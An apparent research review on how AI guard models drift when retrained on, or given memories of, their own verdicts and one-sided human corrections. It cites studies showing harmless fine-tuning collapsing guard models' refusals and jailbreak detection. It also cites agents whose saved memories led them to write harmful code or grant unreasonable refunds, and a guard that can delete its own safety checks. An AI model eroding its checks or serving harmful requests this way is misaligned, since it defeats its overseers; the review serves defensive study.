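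Ensign and colleagues' correction discards records in proportion to how often the officer visits each district. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district and 10% in the other, the software drops 90% of the crimes found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. It can also keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the visit rate. For the guardian, 891 divided by 0.9 and 99 divided by 0.1 both give 990, which removes the false difference between the two counts.

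Reweighting cannot help if the guardian approves no lawyers' requests, because there are no records to weight. It also gives the wrong answer if the guardian approves only the safest tenth of the lawyers' requests, since those reveal little about the rest. For exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance, and that accepted cases resemble rejected ones with the same recorded features. A guardian with a fixed risk threshold fails the first condition because it never approves anything above the threshold. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain every relevant fact.

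### Which mistakes people report

If a guardian learns only from harmful outcomes, every correction is about an action it approved but should have rejected. It tends to become stricter as a result, and it gets no data showing when it has become too strict. A guardian that rejected everything would never approve a harmful action, so it would never be corrected again.

Complaints about blocked work push the guardian toward permissiveness instead, because wrong refusals are easier to notice than leaks. Suppose employees appeal 30% of the 98 false refusals and someone discovers 5% of the 20 false approvals (both rates are invented). The guardian would then receive about 29 corrections a month toward permissiveness and one toward caution.

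Some imbalance in the reports is justified because the guardian makes more false refusals than false approvals. If people reported every mistake, the ratio would be 98 to 20, or about five to one. Unequal reporting raises it to 29 to one. A firm that judged updates by reported mistakes would hardly notice a serious loosening, because an update that doubled false approvals from 20 to 40 would add only one reported leak a month on average.

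In principle, the firm could reweight these reports too, dividing reported false refusals by 0.3 and reported leaks by 0.05 to recover the true totals on average. But the firm does not know what share of leaks is reported, because it cannot count undiscovered leaks. Even at a known rate of 5%, more than a third of months would have no reported leaks, and the reweighted estimate for those months would be zero. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which assumes that reported and discovered crimes follow the true crime rates.

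### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

A simulator can run actions that would be too dangerous in reality, so it can supply the outcomes of actions that a guardian would reject. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues used this approach to train ReGuard, a guardrail built on a small language model, by trial and error in simulated driving and online shopping. The simulator measures how far each situation is from failure. In the shopping task, this margin is the user's budget minus the cart total.

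ReGuard learns to estimate the smallest safety margin if the agent takes the proposed action and then does everything possible to stay safe. If the estimate is negative, failure is unavoidable after that action, so ReGuard replaces the action with a safer one. This lets it catch mistakes that cause failure only later. In one shopping run, the cart started far over budget and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Removing too many cheap items would lower the total at first but leave too few removals for the expensive ones.

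In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 44.4% for a guardrail trained on another language model's judgements of individual actions and 85.2% for a reference system with access to the simulator's true state. In the shopping test, seven of ReGuard's eight carts ended within a $50 budget. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training, did equally well.

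ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56% of the driving actions after which its recovery attempts failed. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which many tasks lack, and that they trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of safety.

The document-sharing firm could build a simple simulator that sends files to a dummy mailbox and checks them for the names of clients who have not consented. The firm could then test the guardian on thousands of forbidden requests without leaking anything. The simulator could not show how a real recipient would use a file, and any error in the consent register would lead to wrong training labels.

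Experts can also label rejected cases directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision, developers can use that decision in place of the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a combination of these labels and observed outcomes in simulations where outcomes existed only for cases that a person had accepted, as with calls to a child-abuse hotline. The combination performed best except in its known failure mode, when experts agree because of a shared mistake rather than expertise.

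For the firm's consent rule, one careful person with access to the contracts may be enough to check the verdicts. At ten minutes each, checking all 278 rejections would take about 46 hours a month. That would confirm 180 rejections and overturn 98. Every correction would favour permissiveness, because it would turn a rejection into an approval. A random sample of 278 approvals would take just as long to check but would contain, on average, fewer than one false approval.

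## Does retraining a guard model's weights damage the constraints it already holds?

Retraining can cause drift even when every label is correct. Suppose the document-sharing firm retrains its guardian only on the 98 rejections that its reviewers overturned. All 98 labels are "approve", and many of the files contain clients' names, as forbidden files do. Training the guardian to release these files could also make it more likely to release forbidden ones, and the new data contains no rejections to counteract this.

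A model that adapts to new data can lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights determine the answers to old and new cases. Each training step moves the weights opposite the gradient of the error on the new example, which is the direction that reduces that error fastest. If *g* is this gradient, *g*′ the gradient for an old case and η the step size, the error on the old case falls by about η(*g* · *g*′). When similar weight changes reduce both errors, *g* · *g*′ is positive and training on one case helps with the other. When it is negative, the error on the old case rises, and ordinary training doesn't check for this. A common remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old cases into the new data so that training takes errors on them into account.

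### How harmless data weakens general models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that chatbots refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on harmless data. One of their datasets was Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safety training. One of their methods uses the formula above to find examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful answers and differ from those of refusals. Another compares the model's internal representations of the examples. After training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by the second method, Llama 2 gave fully harmful answers to 71% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 66% after training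 on 100 openly harmful examples, 13% after training on 100 random examples, and zero before any fine-tuning.

Most of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead found the greatest risk in open-ended questions with long answers, so a firm could not rely on one simple rule about format. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that toxicity filters also struggle to detect such examples. Training on data other than instructions can also do damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral became easier to attack after training on maths, code or sentiment classification. Sentiment classification is perhaps the closest of these to a guardian's work, since it sorts texts into two classes.

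New data may do more harm when it resembles the data that taught a model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained two versions of Llama 2 on different sets of 5,000 safety examples, one as similar to the Alpaca dataset as possible and the other as different as possible. Both versions had harmfulness scores of about 7% at first. Training on Alpaca raised the scores to 44.7% for the version with similar safety data and 39.7% for the other. With sets of 1,000 examples, however, a random selection did worse than the most similar one. Adding safety examples equal to 3% of the Alpaca data limited the scores to 27.7% and 17.3%, respectively.

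A guardian's decision log closely resembles its original training data, and these experiments suggest that this similarity might make the log riskier to train on than unrelated text. But training on correct verdicts also gives the guardian practice at its original task, which training on Alpaca does not, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) tracked individual safety examples during fine-tuning and found that models consistently forgot some more easily than others. Overall forgetting was about twice as high when 10% or 20% of the new data was harmful. In a guardian's log, uncorrected false approvals are the equivalent of harmful data.

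### Why a narrow classifier might be more fragile

A guard model is a language model trained only to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. For each input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, where harmful and harmless inputs tend to occupy different regions. A guard model might separate these regions along only a few directions, whereas a general model's safety behaviour might be spread across more. If so, training that disturbs those few directions could ruin the guard model's ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

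Small disturbances may be enough to break safety classifiers that rely on another model's activations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) added artificial shifts to the numerical summaries of text that these classifiers receive. Performance broke down at shifts of about 1 to 2%. At the largest shift tested, the classifiers' high-confidence answers were right only 36% of the time.

A consent guardian's narrow job also has an advantage, because a developer can collect and rehearse a representative sample of the decisions the guardian has to make. This is hardly possible for a general chatbot.

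### Three guard models after harmless training

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on three published guard models: IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard and the open-source WildGuard. They fine-tuned each model with three passes over 2,000 random Alpaca examples, using a form of LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

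To measure how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, they recorded its activations at the end of each prompt and calculated a Fisher score:

separation = ‖μₕ − μᵦ‖ / (σₕ + σᵦ)

Here μₕ and μᵦ are the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, and σₕ and σᵦ measure each group's spread around its average. The score rises when the two groups move apart or become more compact. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among prompts before and after training. A CKA of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means none of it remains.

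In the table, each cell gives the result for the original model, then after fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with the researchers' remedy.

| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts | Separation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85%, 0%, 75% | 0.68, 0.00, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard | 5%, 15%, 25% | 0.62, 0.47, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35%, 5%, 20% | 0.97, 1.01, 1.08 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.86 |

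Granite Guardian stopped refusing altogether and no longer separated the two groups. LlamaGuard still separated them, but less clearly. WildGuard refused far less, yet its separation score rose slightly, because the spread within the groups shrank even more than the distance between their averages, which fell from 11.0 to 7.9.

WildGuard's result resembles what Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3, a general model. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but its activations had shifted in a direction associated with complying. A guardian could likewise still recognise a forbidden request and approve it anyway. A firm that checked only whether the model separated the two kinds of prompt internally would miss this.

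### A penalty on safety-relevant changes

The remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. Before fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts through the original model and extracted 32 directions from its activations. They gave extra weight to the difference between the two groups' averages, so that this difference would dominate. During fine-tuning, they ran such prompts through both the original model and the changing one. For each prompt, the penalty is

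Σ (*w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ · (*h*new − *h*old))²

where *h*new and *h*old are the activations of the two models, *u*ᵢ is one of the 32 directions and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The sum runs over all the directions, at several layers of the model. A change outside these directions costs nothing, so the model remains free to learn the new task there. The full training error is the task error plus λ times the average penalty. The software increases λ when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions and reduces it when they agree.

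The penalty brought Granite Guardian's refusals back to 75%, but WildGuard recovered only half of what it had lost. On four public sets of harmful prompts, though, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. In the physical-harm category, the rate rose from zero to 10%, probably because of a single prompt. Hossain and colleagues attribute the rise to having too few prompts about physical harm among those used for the penalty, which would mean that the penalty protects only what its examples cover.

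The paper describes the weights *w*ᵢ as Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a change, but its formula computes only the average squared activation along each direction.

### Did Granite Guardian forget, or did it break?

The refusal rates come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard's decline from 35% to 5% is a drop from seven refusals to one. The keywords also seem poorly suited to guard models. Before any fine-tuning, the search classed 90% of LlamaGuard's answers as "ambiguous", neither refusing nor complying, probably because guard models usually output a label such as "unsafe", which contains none of the phrases of a polite refusal. LlamaGuard's apparent improvement from 5% to 15% after fine-tuning may mean only that it had begun to write sentences. Keyword searches can mislead with general models too. In He and colleagues'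 experiment, the rate of harmful answers was 94.6% when measured by keywords and 71% when judged by a language model.

Granite Guardian's results may also reflect a numerical fault. Its separation score, its CKA, the distance between its two averages and the similarity between its old and new activations were all 0.00. Forgetting might bring harmful and harmless prompts close together, but making them identical to two decimal places would be strange. A numerical fault could have turned every activation to zero, which would produce all four readings. Hossain and colleagues report no check for such a fault and no repeat runs. The run with the penalty gave ordinary readings, so a fault need not have affected the whole experiment. No independent replication appears to have been published.

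The researchers attribute the collapse to Granite Guardian's safety knowledge being concentrated in a few directions. They report that 77% of the change in its activations lay within the 32 chosen directions, compared with 65% for WildGuard and 51% for LlamaGuard. But they chose those directions partly because activations vary most along them, so large changes of any kind would tend to appear there. Their comparison with general models, whose refusals fell by about 55 percentage points in Qi and colleagues' work, also mixes results from different prompts and scoring methods.

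Even if the collapse was real, it came from training on Alpaca, not on a decision log. Alpaca contains instructions and helpful answers, so it taught the guard models a different job. All of Granite Guardian's answers became "ambiguous", which Hossain and colleagues interpret as incoherent text. At the document-sharing firm, the effect of such a failure would depend on the software around the guardian. If the software sends an email only after an explicit approval, all 10,000 requests a month would stop and everyone would notice. If it blocks only the emails that the guardian explicitly rejects, all 200 forbidden requests would go through. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can badly damage a guard model, but a guardian retrained on its own verdicts would probably keep producing verdicts, so any drift would be harder to see.

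### What happens when the new data suits the job

Guard models have fared better when developers retrained them on examples of the task they perform. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updated a small guard model on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. On 954 ordinary prompts from the model's original domain, its F1 score stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4 points. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Hossain and colleagues also used LoRA, so its small added weights alone cannot explain why the two results differ.

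When Yang and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the score was 80%. That may overstate how well the model worked, because 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe, and a guard that labelled every prompt unsafe would score 80.3% if the unsafe class counts as positive. The fully retrained model also caught every jailbreak, as such a guard would. All the new training examples were unsafe, so the model may have learned to reject nearly everything. Training on the firm's 98 approvals could likewise push its guardian towards approving nearly everything.

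The longest record comes from a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates that the security company Sangfor made to its guard model between April and June 2026. After the sixth update, the model scored higher than the original on five of six general benchmarks. On the other, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.8 during the updates, then recovered to 76.8. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product.

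Sangfor retrains its guard from the base model each round, using all the data retained so far. The guard therefore always trains on earlier cases again, and weight changes from a bad round don't carry over. The guard in use helps choose the new examples but does not label them. Once people confirm a threat, other language models write harmful and harmless examples for it, and a separate step checks the labels. The current guard then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example the guard gets wrong or is uncertain about, along with some easy ones.

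In a test on requests for help with gambling, training without the easy examples raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 1.5% to 8.8% and lowered the share of harmful ones caught from 98.9% to 89.9%. A firm that retrained its guardian only on overturned verdicts would also leave out its easy cases.

Other systems train guards repeatedly on newly discovered attacks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes two such systems. DARWIN generates new jailbreaks and trains successive guards on them. BraveGuard turns newly found threats into computer tasks and trains on records of agents attempting them. Both improved on their own benchmarks, but the survey cautions that better detection does not show that the examples used for an update are safe to learn from.

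### The closest test of learning from one's own verdicts

No published experiment appears to have retrained a guardian's weights on its own verdicts about an agent's actions and then tested it against its original constraint. The closest is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which studied a guard that judged prompts sent to chatbots. The dataset contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. People labelled the first month's prompts. After that, the guard labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far.

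Retraining improved the guard. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for a guard that was never retrained. A guard retrained weekly on human labels also caught 99.7%. Piet and colleagues attribute the result to jailbreaks changing slowly enough for the guard to recognise each week's from earlier ones. Repetition must have helped too, since about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates.

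Self-labelling worked less well when the guard started out weaker. When people labelled only the first week and the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, the self-trained guard caught 97.5%, compared with 98.0% without retraining. With monthly instead of weekly retraining, it caught 96.7%. With human labels, the guard caught 99.8% in both cases. The gap was similar when the researchers froze most of the model and retrained only its final classifying layer. That guard caught 99.9% with human labels but 95.6% with its own, less than the 96.4% it caught without retraining. These were single runs, and results for the guard without retraining varied by about two points between repeats in the main experiment, so the small losses compared with no retraining could be chance. The gaps of two to four points between human labels and the guard's own are less likely to be chance.

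The way Piet and colleagues scored the guard could also hide drift. They compared versions at the same false-alarm rate, which requires using the true labels to set the threshold. A guard that had grown more lenient overall, but still ranked jailbreaks above harmless prompts, would score as well as before. The document-sharing firm could not reset its threshold this way, so its guardian would keep the old one and approve more.

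The guard had a clearer weakness against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks written by two automated methods that were absent from their data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. They did not train the guard on the attacks it missed. If they had, its own labels would have marked those attacks as harmless.

Some designs delay or avoid retraining the main model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* first retrains small probes that read a safety classifier's activations, and fine-tunes the classifier itself only if repeated attempts with more audited labels fail. Kim and colleagues' system stores everything it learns in memory instead.

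## Is it safer to freeze the model and let it learn through memory?

Freezing a guardian's weights prevents retraining from damaging them. The guardian can still learn through its memory, because the software adds relevant lessons to the model's instructions. But each verdict then depends on those lessons as well as on the weights, so the guardian can drift even though the weights don't change.

LiSA, which researchers at Google and Seoul National University published in May 2026, keeps the model frozen and learns through memory. It learns from people's corrections of its verdicts, not from the verdicts themselves.

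### From a user's report to a rule

At first, LiSA's fixed base model judges every request on its own and returns "allow" or "refuse". Users report some of its mistakes and say what the verdict should have been. At regular intervals, a larger language model reads the new reports and drafts up to three broad rules, each recommending one of the two verdicts. The software then merges rules with similar wording. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, LiSA learned a rule that people in confidential roles may share general or public information, such as event schedules.

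Broad rules can fail when small details change the right answer. It may be fine to mention that a friend went to a public lecture on interfaith dialogue, but not that he went to a meeting of a radical fringe group. When LiSA finds similar reported cases with different correct verdicts, it writes local rules for both verdicts and lists the details that separate the cases.

When a new request arrives, LiSA looks up at most two broad rules and two local rules about similar situations, along with a few past cases. It drops any broad rule that lacks enough evidence. The base model then decides which of the remaining rules apply and returns a verdict. If no rules remain, the base model judges the request as it would have before LiSA learned any rules.

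### How much evidence a broad rule needs

LiSA counts the cases that support each rule, *s*, and the cases that contradict it, *c*. It first treats every accuracy for the rule from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then uses these counts to update the probabilities to a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. The rule's confidence score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, so the rule's accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher. With no contradictions, the score is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1).

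| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.94 |

A simple success rate would give a rule with one supporting case the same perfect score as a rule with 50. Under LiSA's default threshold of 0.55, a rule needs five supporting cases if no case contradicts it and seven if one does.

Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of a rule that passes is at most one minus the threshold, plus 5%. At the default threshold this limit is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Most rules should do better. A rule with five supporting cases and no contradictions, for example, has an expected error rate of one in seven. But these calculations assume that the counted cases are a fair sample of the situations where the rule applies.

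The counts are rough. A new rule starts with credit for every report in its batch that called for the same verdict, even if the report concerned something else. Merging similar rules adds their counts together, so a report can be counted twice if both rules were drafted from its batch. This may help explain how the rule about public information reached 170 supporting cases in a simulation of only 500 requests, most of which the guardian probably judged correctly. Later reports change a rule's counts only if the model had been given the rule when it made the reported mistake.

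LiSA has separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse. A firm that feared leaks more than delays could keep the threshold at 0.55 for refusals and raise it to 0.9 for approvals. A rule that allows would then need 28 supporting cases and no contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest this option but don't show that it works. In their simulations, the surviving rules often had so much evidence that changing the thresholds was not an informative test.

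Local rules are exempt from the confidence test because they come from conflicting cases and the test would often remove them. Two reported cases with opposite verdicts are enough to create a pair of local rules, so one mistaken report could produce a rule favouring approval. But the model receives the number of cases supporting each local rule and can decide that the rule doesn't apply.

### LiSA in simulated use

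Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether it is appropriate to share information, and AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by AI agents. The privacy simulations lasted ten days with 50 requests a day, and the AgentHarm simulation lasted five days with 60 a day. At the end of each day, the guardian received the correct verdict for each request it had judged wrongly. The researchers then tested it on cases that it never learned from.

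Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with the base model alone and three other forms of memory. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of safety checks. Synapse retrieves similar past cases. ReasoningBank turns mistakes into broad rules but has no local rules or confidence test. Synapse and ReasoningBank were made for agents, so Kim and colleagues adapted both for use in a guardian.

The table gives the final scores, averaged over the three sets, when the reported corrections were all correct and when the researchers randomly reversed 10% or 20% of them. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse".

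| Labels reversed | Base model alone | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

Broad rules helped ReasoningBank when the corrections were right, but a wrong correction could become a rule that affected many later verdicts. Wrong corrections hurt Synapse less because each one affected only similar cases.

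When every correction was right, removing LiSA's confidence test lowered its average score only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.959, while removing its local rules lowered it to 0.931. With 20% of the labels reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the confidence test, 0.883 with a test based on simple success rates, and 0.917 with the Beta score.

The score also depends on which model writes the rules. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write them and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge requests. When Flash-Lite did both, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.915.

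These results are good evidence that a frozen guardian can learn from reliable corrections. They are weaker evidence about drift, because macro-F1, like a total count of errors, can improve while false approvals increase. The simulations also assumed that someone reported every mistake.

### A guard that edits its own checklist

AGrail is closer to a guardian that learns from its own verdicts, because it can update its memory without human correction. For each proposed action, it looks up the safety checks it stored for similar actions. One copy of a language model revises the list by merging repeated checks and adding missing ones. A second copy works through the list, and the software blocks the action if any check fails. The second copy also deletes checks it considers redundant, incorrect or an obstacle to legitimate actions. AGrail saves the remaining checks for next time.

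Suppose the document-sharing firm used AGrail and its list included a check that every client named in a file had consented. If the second copy wrongly classified this check as blocking a legitimate request, it could delete the check and approve the file. The next similar request would start with the shorter list. The first copy compares the list with fixed written safety criteria, so it might restore the check, but nothing guarantees that it would.

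Luo and colleagues found that memory made AGrail more accurate with two models that are now old. On a set of web tasks with access rules, a version built on GPT-4o mini was right 67.9% of the time without memory, 70.9% with a memory filled during training and then frozen, and 84.1% when it kept updating its memory during the test. With the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.1%.

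The order of the cases strongly affected the weaker model, GPT-4o mini. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the same cases three times, its accuracy averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, while Claude's averaged 99.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Two guardians with the same weak model and original constraint could therefore come to apply different standards just because they saw requests in a different order.

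In another test, Luo and colleagues filled the memory with irrelevant checks and presented the same action repeatedly. The stored checks moved towards the correct ones and settled after about four rounds. This is encouraging, but a real guardian sees a changing mix of actions, and nobody tells it which checks are correct.

### What freezing the model protects

Memory is easier to inspect than weights. People can read the stored rules, compare them with last month's and restore an earlier copy. Removing harmful memories can also undo much of their effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave AI agents a memory that looked as if it had already drifted, and attacks on the agents succeeded far less often once that memory was removed.

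Rolling back a single LiSA rule is harder than restoring a whole copy. LiSA rebuilds its broad rules from stored drafts at each refresh, so a deleted rule could return unless someone also deleted the drafts it came from. It rebuilds local rules the same way, from the reported cases.

Reading the rules may not reveal the drift either. The rule about public information makes an exception for protected personal data, but a guardian might decide that a client's publicly listed address is not protected. The firm's original constraint covers all personal data. Reviewers who didn't compare the rule with that constraint might well accept it because it seems sensible.

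Other parts of the system can still change when the model's weights are frozen. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system that updates its safety instructions, memory, skills, permission policy and guard policy during use. An update to the permission policy can loosen a guardian's standard directly, so a firm also has to decide who may edit each part.

### When nobody reports the wrong approvals

LiSA's confidence test depends on contradictions, and people notice wrong refusals more often than leaks. In the earlier example, the firm received 29 corrections a month towards permissiveness and one towards caution. If it gave LiSA these reports in a single monthly batch, each new rule favouring approval would start with 29 supporting cases and one contradiction, and score 0.86, while each new rule favouring refusal would start with the reverse and score about 0.01. At the default threshold, the model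 would receive only the permissive broad rules.

Raising the threshold for those rules to 0.9 might only delay them. If similar reports came in the next month and LiSA drafted similar rules, merging would raise the counts to 58 and 2, and the score would barely pass 0.9.

LiSA could eventually withdraw a bad rule, but slowly. After the first month, a permissive rule would need 13 more contradictions for its score to fall below 0.55. If someone discovered one leak in 20, it would take about 260 false approvals to produce those contradictions, because undiscovered leaks don't change the score. New reports of wrong refusals could raise the score again in the meantime.

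The experiment with reversed labels does not cover this problem, because random reversals affect both kinds of correction at the same rate and leave correct reports that can contradict the wrong ones. When leaks go unreported, there may be almost no contradictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in real use could be delayed, related to one another or systematically wrong, and that their proofs do not cover the whole feedback loop. *MemEvoBench* tested biased user feedback, though on agents, and found them susceptible to it.

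### Safety losses in agents that learn through memory

Experiments show that memory alone can make an agent much less safe, even when its model is frozen. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent repair software for three rounds and save strategies from its work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its instructions. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

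Memory can make an agent less safe even when it contains only experience from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, filled agents' memories with such experience, then tested the agents on harmful tasks. All seven models tested became less safe. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

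To test whether longer instructions explained the change, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The figures were then 38% and 17%, close to the originals. Retrieving more memories also made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the memories focused on how to complete tasks and contained little about when to stop. In the household simulations, safety fell early and no model returned to its starting level.

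A guardian judges actions, whereas those agents carry them out. Kim and colleagues made a guardian more accurate by adapting ReasoningBank, a memory system that Zhao and colleagues used in some of their experiments. The content of the memory probably explains much of the difference in results. Zhao and colleagues' agents stored completed tasks, while the guardian stored mistakes along with the correct verdicts. But if a guardian received 29 requests for leniency for every request for caution, its memory would be almost as one-sided as the agents'.

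Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to connect refunds with good ratings. The exact size of the collapse is uncertain because each test had only ten questions.

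LiSA's confidence test offers some protection. A broad rule based on that one refund would score 0.22 and never reach the model, unless unrelated reports in the same batch had raised its count. But LiSA also shows the model past cases, which don't have to pass the test.

When Zhao and colleagues added refusals of harmful tasks to the memory, the agents stayed safer but completed fewer harmless tasks. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in guards that remember attacks and then block harmless requests that resemble them. The paper's guard stores the reasons to block a harmful request together with the reasons to permit a similar harmless one. It refused 7 to 14% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, compared with 28 to 85% for earlier guards.

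Ming and colleagues, who retrain their guard's weights, object that a memory-based guard can store an attack only after encountering it, and then handles variations poorly. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the design. Their guard kept an F1 score of 87 to 88% when they tested it on different kinds of attack from the one in its memory.

Other designs try to limit the harm a lesson can do before it takes effect. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates how risky each retrieved memory is and neutralises the dangerous ones before the agent acts. Its risk threshold stays fixed during use. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), new attacks and disputed verdicts can prompt an investigation, but they never change the guard's written policy automatically.

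## Does human review correct the drift or add to it?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on reviewers judging cases correctly. But they may agree with the guardian without examining the case, and even careful reviewers may change their idea of the right answer as they see more verdicts.

At the document-sharing firm, reviewers could correct single verdicts, for example when an employee appeals a refusal. They could audit a sample of verdicts to estimate how often the guardian is wrong. They could also sign off updates, deciding whether a retrained guardian replaces the current one. A mistaken correction affects one file and adds one wrong label. A careless audit misses drift that has already happened, and a careless sign-off applies drift to every later request.

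### Reviewers who trust the guardian too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without examining the case. Reviewers with this bias may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

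A high approval rate does not prove automation bias. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, but even a perfect reviewer at the document-sharing firm would approve 98% of requests, because only 2% break the constraint. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because every tester should have refused the command and 86% of them did not.

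Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. At the firm, only one approval in 486 is wrong.

Deference also contaminates the training data, because the log records copied verdicts as human labels. Suppose people supply 10% of the new labels, and nearly all of these confirm the guardian's verdict. If reviewers examine only one in ten of the cases they confirm, the human share is effectively 1%, which raises Taori and Hashimoto's upper bound on bias tenfold.

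### Medical models retrained on their own influence

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of contamination with data from about 31,000 intensive care stays. The models predicted which patients would die. If such a model wrongly predicts a death and the doctors believe it, they may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the hospital's records will show the prediction as correct.

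In the simulation, each false prediction of death became a recorded death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. The researchers retrained the model on these records and repeated the process. When the doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate (the share of survivors it predicted would die) kept rising. The researchers reset the decision threshold after every update to hold this rate at 20%, but they had to use the corrupted labels, and the rate on clean test data still rose.

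AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, whatever the threshold, and for one type of model it stayed stable while the false positive rate rose. Piet and colleagues' scoring could have hidden drift in their jailbreak guard for a similar reason.

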